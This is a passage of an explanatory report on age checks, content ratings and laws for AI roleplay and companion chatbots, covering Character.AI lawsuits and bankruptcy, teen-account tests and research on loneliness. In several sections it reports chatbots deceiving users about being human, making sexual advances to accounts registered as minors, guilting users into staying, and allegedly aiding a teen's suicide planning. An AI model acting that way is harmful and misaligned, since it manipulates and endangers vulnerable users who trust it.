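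OpenAI could have made "verified" mean something stronger by requiring everyone who wanted erotica to show a document or pass a face check. The 12% error would then have mattered far less, because prediction would only have decided whom to ask first. However, OpenAI would have lost some adult users and had to collect sensitive data about the rest.

OpenAI's council of advisers on wellbeing had unanimously opposed the plan in January, partly because they feared users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The launch slipped twice, and on 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority reported that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment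 before deciding. According to The Decoder, the company still said adult mode was coming. The age errors were one of several reasons for shelving the feature, so better age prediction might not have led OpenAI to launch it.

### What regulators accept as proof of age

**United Kingdom.** Ofcom states in its guidance that self-declaration of age can't be highly effective. Services judge other methods on technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. Ofcom urges services that rely on age inference to replace or supplement it unless they have reliable evidence that it works. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, considers inference useful for finding under-13s who have got past a proper age check, but not as a substitute for that check.

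How much of this applies to AI roleplay depends on the type of service. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, which includes libraries of user-made characters. But the Act, as Parliament passed it in 2023, excludes text on its own from its definition of pornographic content, so the medic's love scene, however explicit, would not have triggered the duty to check ages unless it came with pictures. The Act does not exempt text that encourages suicide or self-harm. The government also plans to ban under-16s from certain social media services from spring 2027, which would require reliably telling 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds. Based on the face tests, that will be very difficult without documents.

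**Australia.** Australian rules cover chatbots more directly. Industry codes that eSafety registered in September 2025 took effect for companion chatbots in March 2026, and they require services that can produce sexually explicit or self-harm material to check that a user is an adult first. In October 2025 eSafety also sent legal notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they protected children. It found that none of the four had robust age checks. A separate law bars under-16s from holding accounts on some social media platforms and fines platforms that don't take reasonable steps to enforce it.

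The Australian government had paid for a trial of the available technology. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A* concluded that age assurance can be private, robust and effective, and that no single method suits every use. The Free Speech Union of Australia, an advocacy group, disputed the first conclusion, arguing that one system the trial recommended would treat over 40% of 10-year-olds as over 16. Even if vendors perform well on average, an operator's results depend on the system it chooses.

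The bipartisan GUARD Act in the US Congress would ban minors from AI companion chatbots and require age verification (*OpenAI's adult mode hits second delay over child safety concerns*, 2026). It would also make it a crime for a company to knowingly provide children with chatbots that can produce sexual content. The Federal Trade Commission has been investigating how companies' chatbots affect children and teenagers.

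California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to protect users they know to be minors by reminding them to take breaks and taking steps against sexually explicit material. An operator that never checks ages will know of very few minors. A second California law, AB 1043, is due to apply from January 2027. It requires operating systems to ask for the user's age when someone sets up a device, and to pass an age range to apps. An app that receives this signal counts as knowing the user's age range, which closes much of the gap left by SB 243. But this is still a declared age, because the law accepts whatever age the account holder states. It may be more accurate than an age typed into a roleplay app, because a parent often sets up a younger child's phone and has no reason to overstate the child's age to reach a particular story.

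### The privacy objection

The first argument against checking everyone's age is that the data can leak. Discord let users appeal a wrong age estimate by sending in a government ID, and a breach at 5CA, its customer service contractor, may have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users. A leak from a roleplay service could do more harm, since a thief might be able to match a passport to its owner's private love scenes.

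Ofcom surveyed people who had stopped using online pornography because they were worried about proving their age, and 75% of them feared that sites would not protect their information. The share among all users will be lower, since these people were worried enough to stop.

The usual reply is that an age check need not leave behind data that could be stolen. Two social media services told Ofcom that they process faces only on the user's device, and several pornography sites learn only whether the user passed. Some companies that sell checks delete images within an hour. A roleplay operator could use an outside company in this way, without sharing users' stories with it or receiving images of their faces.

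This answer depends on companies doing what they promise. The Australian trial praised providers' attention to privacy, but it also found that some were building tools, which nobody had asked for, that would let regulators or police retrace how a person had proved their age. John Pane, who chairs the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, resigned from the trial's advisory board over its preliminary findings, according to the group's *Age Assurance Technology Trial final report released*. Clear rules that forbid keeping the data would meet this objection better than vendors' assurances about their intentions.

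### The free-speech objection

An age check also keeps out adults who are legally entitled to use the site. Visits to about 21,000 adult sites in the UK fell by roughly a third after checks began in July 2025. Some of the lost visits were by children, whom the law meant to exclude, and others were probably by people using virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. Daily users of VPN apps in the UK rose from 1.2 million to 2.2 million. But in a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity, 47% of adults reported watching less pornography since the checks began, so some of the loss was lawful use by adults.

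American courts have treated age-check laws differently depending on how much of a service is adult material. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority accepted that the checks burden adults but considered this incidental to keeping such material from children. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked another Texas law, which would have made app stores verify everyone's age, and compared it to making every bookshop check each customer's age at the door.

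A roleplay library falls between these two cases. Much of it is romance, and most of its characters are no more explicit than a paperback. Checking every user's age on entry would resemble the bookshop in the judge's comparison, while checking only users who open explicit characters would be closer to the law that the Supreme Court upheld.

Declared content levels let a service check age only when a user tries to open adult content. Ofcom found five social media services that do this, partly to collect less data, and only a small share of their users completed a check. AI Dungeon could do the same by replacing the tick box in front of its Mature level with a real age check and leaving Safe and Moderate open to anyone. Adults who use only those two levels would not have to prove their age.

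Such a service would still have to make Moderate safe for a 15-year-old, since it wouldn't know which people on that level were children. Some teenagers faced with an age check would also go elsewhere. Ofcom found that almost half of the pornography sites children visited had no age checks, and that children could find them through search engines. Regulators reply that they can extend enforcement to smaller sites and involve search engines and app stores. Until they do, an age check on a careful service will protect children who would otherwise stumble on adult material there better than it protects those who go looking for it.

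## Prohibited content and harms that a rating does not describe

Even with perfect age checks, ratings would leave some problems unsolved. Operators ban some material for adults as well as minors because it is illegal or could hurt people other than the reader. Many of the allegations in families' lawsuits against chatbot companies concern how a character treated their child, which labels for sex and violence don't cover.

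### What no label can make acceptable

A rating tells people roughly what is in a work so they can accept or decline it. That is enough for a description of the soldier's wound, which affects only the adult who chose to read it. The reader's agreement counts for much less when the text could hurt somebody else. If the sergeant explains how to build a bomb and the model supplies accurate quantities, the instructions work just as well outside the story. The story loses very little without them, because the sergeant can still sound like an expert.

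The most familiar hard limit is the ban on sexual content involving minors, though the law behind it differs between countries. Criminal law in Canada and Australia covers some written descriptions as well as pictures. In the United States, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that only appear to show minors in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), partly because making them harmed no real child. A written story is criminal there only if it is obscene, meaning that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, is patently offensive by community standards, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Prosecutors rarely bring such cases over text alone, but in 2008 Karen Fletcher, who ran a website of stories about the sexual abuse of children, pleaded guilty to distributing obscenity.

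An American operator's hard limit is therefore usually stricter than the law. The operator's own model would write the prohibited scene, on request and in any quantity, and the operator couldn't know whether the user had a real child in mind. These concerns apply even if an invented child can't be harmed. AO3 allows such stories if they carry the right label, but it only hosts what its users write.

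### Tags without enforcement

Graphika's 2025 study *Character Flaws* covers five large services where people publish characters. Graphika, a company that maps online communities, found more than 10,000 characters that their creators had openly labelled as sexualised minors or as taking part in roleplay about them. Nearly all were on one site, where people share character files that others can copy and use elsewhere. The other four services had more than 100 between them.

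The analysts searched for labels and did not talk to these characters. Their count leaves out characters with no label, and it may include some that a well-trained model would refuse to play. Because one site dominates the total, the total is weak evidence about a typical roleplay service. Graphika argues that such roleplay can lead people to illegal material, but it bases this claim on its earlier research, and the count doesn't test it.

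The labels were apparently accurate, but that didn't prevent the harm. AO3 lets readers use a tag either to avoid a subject or to find it. When the material is something nobody should publish, a searchable tag helps the people who want it find it. The owners of the site that hosted these characters could have used the same tag to find them in minutes. Since so many were still online, it seems the owners either had no rule against them or did not enforce it.

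An operator that starts removing characters by tag will probably get good results the first time, but creators then have a reason to stop labelling. Graphika found that some were already disguising what their characters were. The operator then has to check the creator's full text and what the model writes. It can't depend on users' standards instead. On Reddit, people who made adult characters largely agreed that under-18s should stay off adult platforms, but they disagreed about what sexual scenarios fiction should allow.

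The ban also depends on knowing a character's age, and the test by Kieserman and colleagues showed that a model can get this wrong when the fields a creator fills in conflict. An operator could require one age field for every character in a romance, refuse any value under 18, and include that age in every request to the model. Most of the operator's automatic blocks would still be mistakes, so a person should review each case before anyone loses an account.

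Enforcement after a complaint can be slow too, as Kieserman's team found when they reported a character to Character.AI. Regulators have mostly responded by making operators explain themselves, as Australia's eSafety did with legal notices to four companies in October 2025. Two of those companies ran services that Graphika had examined. In August 2025, 44 US state attorneys general warned AI companies about sexualised conversations with children. In Britain, testers who checked whether a model could produce sexual images of children risked committing an offence themselves, so in November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised testers run these checks.

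### What families and states allege

Consumer groups tested a Character.AI character that presented itself as a therapist. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes its promise to the tester: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." In late 2026 the company put its users' chats up for sale along with the platform. A content rating would have put the conversation in the mildest category because it had no violence, sex or swearing.

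Megan Garcia brought the best-known lawsuit, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had been playing a character himself while talking to one from *Game of Thrones*, and Blake and colleagues note that the roleplay extended into deeply personal problems. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, but not for claims about its ideas or expression. A rating describes the expression, so it does not cover the alleged design defects behind the surviving product claims.

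Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reported that the other suits came from families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the court documents don't disclose the settlement terms. Because the cases settled, no court decided whether the app's design contributed to a death.

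Kentucky sued the company the same week, becoming the first state to bring such a case. The state's lawyers challenge Character.AI's human-like design, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Such claims have spread beyond roleplay. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reports a suit alleging that Google's general assistant, Gemini, helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide.

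Character.AI's bankruptcy petition of 12 October 2026 makes any remaining private claims harder to pursue, because a petition normally halts private lawsuits against a company, though not most enforcement by states. The company is also trying to sell its assets free of existing claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026), so people it owes money would usually have to seek a share of the proceeds. The lawsuits were probably not the only cause of the bankruptcy. The company had over $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

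Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia oppose the sale of Character.AI's assets. They count 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). The company has since excluded the minors' accounts and expects to complete the sale around 31 December. The accounts of minors who registered as adults would presumably still be included.

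### Tests with teenagers' accounts

In 2025 ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, the two groups behind the review of App Store ratings, also tested Character.AI. Adult researchers used accounts registered to children aged 13 to 15 and spent 50 hours talking to 50 characters. They recorded 669 interactions that they considered harmful, about one every four and a half minutes:

| Category | Harmful interactions | Share |
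|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | 44% |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | 26% |
| Violence, harm to self and others | 98 | 15% |
| Mental health risks | 58 | 9% |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | 7% |

Ordinary descriptors for sex, violence and language might have warned a parent about much of the first, third and fifth categories, but they would have missed the other two, which make up about a third of the total. Even in the first category, a descriptor for sexual content couldn't distinguish a love scene between two characters from an adult character courting someone who has said they are 13.

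The rate shouldn't be applied to ordinary teenagers, because both groups campaign for stricter rules, they decided what counted as harmful, and the testers could steer conversations towards harmful content. The test still shows that accounts with a teenager's declared age could encounter this behaviour at the time. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors about two months later.

### What young users get out of it

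Teenagers who like these services describe something quite different. Blake and colleagues read 148 posts by under-18s on Character.AI's Discord server and grouped their reasons for using characters into restoration (comfort and venting), exploration (making up stories) and transformation (working out who they are). One 14-year-old who loved theatre had made an unhinged troupe of travelling actors, and a 13-year-old had made an adventure camp. Others said characters had given them ideas for stories they then wrote on Wattpad, or had improved their writing.

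These are self-reports from enthusiasts, and nobody measured whether anyone's writing improved. About 15% of the 13- to 17-year-olds on the server mentioned a mental health concern when introducing themselves, compared with 12% of adults. Even among these fans, 57% of about 4,000 respondents to a user-organised poll in March 2025 chose 17 as the minimum age for using Character.AI unsupervised.

The same character can be good for one user and bad for another. Blake and colleagues describe a type of character called the Soother, which offers comfort. One teenager might talk to a Soother for ten minutes after a bad day, much as many people use a diary, while another who talks to it for seven hours instead of telling a parent may need help. The character could produce the same text in both cases, so a rating based on the text would not distinguish them.

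Blake and colleagues also warn that researchers can mistake play for harm. They cite an analysis in which Anthropic's classifiers often labelled *Dungeons & Dragons* roleplay as harmful, and they suspect that some research infers distress from posts that were jokes. This is a fair objection to counting harmful interactions from transcripts alone, as the two campaign groups did, but it doesn't justify dismissing cases where a character makes sexual advances to a user who gives their age as 13.

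### What experiments have found

The controlled evidence comes mostly from adults and is mixed. In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The experiments measured immediate relief, over no more than a week.

A longer trial was less encouraging. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to four weeks of text or voice conversations with ChatGPT, which were personal, impersonal or open-ended. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Neither study tested teenagers, or the romances and war stories people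 play on roleplay services.

The clearest experimental result concerns how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps and found that more than a third of the replies tried to keep the user there, for example by using guilt or hinting that they would miss something. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies made people engage up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye. The researchers controlled which reply people saw, so the reply itself caused the difference. Staying a little longer in an experiment is not dependence, but an operator can easily detect and stop such replies.

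### Adults who pass every age check

Age-based protections do not protect vulnerable adults. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a flirtatious Meta chatbot had assured Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old with cognitive difficulties after a stroke, that it was a real woman and had given him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to the city and later died of his injuries. An age check would have correctly identified him as an adult, and the level of sexual content was not the main problem.

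The attorneys general of 42 states and territories raised this in a letter to 13 AI companies in December 2025. The Morristown Minute reported that New Jersey's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, named the elderly and people with mental illnesses alongside children.

OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 suggest how many people might be at risk. In a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, each group would include roughly 1.2 million people. OpenAI detected these signs automatically, so the totals are rough, and the two groups may overlap. Emotional attachment was also one of the risks OpenAI wanted to study before launching its adult mode, and a verified adult would learn nothing about that risk from an "explicit" label.

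### Laws about conduct

Several legislatures now regulate how a chatbot behaves instead of what its stories contain. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts video game characters only if they talk only about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. The medic's war story would probably not qualify for the exemption on a service with a Mature level.

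Besides its rules for known minors, SB 243 sets duties that apply whatever the user's age. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. It must also have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring at-risk users to crisis services. A person harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires crisis procedures and a reminder at least every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human.

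Other measures deal with what a chatbot claims about itself or its feelings:

| Measure | What it would restrict |
|---|---|
| Illinois law on AI therapy (2025) | Using AI to provide therapy |
| GUARD Act, a bill in the US Congress | Chatbots claiming to be human or a licensed professional |
| Draft rules from China's internet regulator (December 2025) | Designs that manipulate emotions or encourage dependence, with a human to take over when a user mentions suicide |
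| House Bill 2225 in Washington State (2026) | Manipulating minors to prolong use, such as feigning distress when they want to leave |

Many of these duties don't depend on the user's age, so they can protect both a 76-year-old and a teenager who gave a false birth date. States can also enforce them when a company changes hands. The attorneys general opposing the Character.AI sale told the bankruptcy court that nobody can transfer the platform without the safeguards that companion chatbot laws require (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

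Disclosure is the easiest duty to meet and probably the least useful. Setzer's chats included a message saying that everything the characters said was made up, and *The New York Times* reported that he knew the character wasn't a real person. That is one case, but most people who play a field medic also know that the officer is a model. A reminder would help someone like Wongbandue more, as long as the character didn't contradict it.

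Crisis procedures matter more, and fiction makes them difficult to apply. If the medic says "I can't go on" after losing a patient, a system that immediately shows a helpline number will spoil the scene, and after several false alarms the player may stop reading the notices. But failing to notice a player who really needs help is much worse. A reasonable compromise is to pause the character and ask the player, outside the story, whether they are talking about themselves.

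Screening users for distress also creates very sensitive records. Hong reported that the data in the proposed Character.AI sale included internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. Rules that require crisis detection should therefore limit how long operators can keep the results and forbid their sale.

Limits on emotional claims could easily become a blanket filter on romance. Jealous and obsessive characters are common among the most popular characters on Character.AI, so people evidently enjoy such stories. A workable rule would depend on whom the character is addressing. An officer can beg a medic not to leave the field station as part of a love story, but the same plea is manipulation when it answers a player who has typed that they have to go to bed. The model should then drop the role and let the player go.

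### Whether a descriptor for relationships could work

Rating boards already label design features, such as in-game purchases, as well as depicted content. Under PEGI's criteria for 2026, a game that rewards players for returning each day gets at least a 7, and one that punishes them for staying away gets a 12. A character that complains when the user has been gone too long resembles the second kind of game.

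A roleplay service could likewise tell people that its characters remember them, contact them or express love for them. Apple's question about romantic companions is the nearest existing equivalent, but it produces one rating for the whole app. Separate descriptors would say more, and some are easier to keep accurate than others:

| Feature | Can the operator declare it accurately? | Sensible response |
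|---|---|---|
| The character remembers the user between conversations | Yes, the operator builds this feature | Label it and let users turn it off |
| The character contacts the user to bring them back | Yes | Label it, with the default set to off |
| The character poses as a therapist or doctor | Usually, from the creator's text | Ban claims to be a real professional |
| The character professes love for the user | Partly, since the model can begin this unprompted | Label it after test conversations |
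| The character pleads when the user leaves | Partly, for the same reason | Ban it outside the story |
| The user becomes dependent | No, it depends on the person | Watch for signs such as very long sessions |

Blake and colleagues describe a real example of the second row, in which Character.AI sent users emails from new characters to draw them into more conversations. An operator that builds such a feature can't claim not to have known about it, as it might if the model added a wound to the story on the fortieth turn.

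Labels for these features would have the same weaknesses as existing ratings. Many games with loot boxes carried no loot box label, and a label saying that a character encourages attachment might attract lonely users, just as an adult rating can attract teenagers. The labels would be most useful to parents comparing apps, while someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year would probably ignore them.

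A setting would help those users more than a label would. Before a character first contacts a user outside a conversation, the service could ask whether the user wants this, and ask again every few months. A user who is already attached to a character might say yes every time, so the operator would still have to stop characters from pressuring users to stay.
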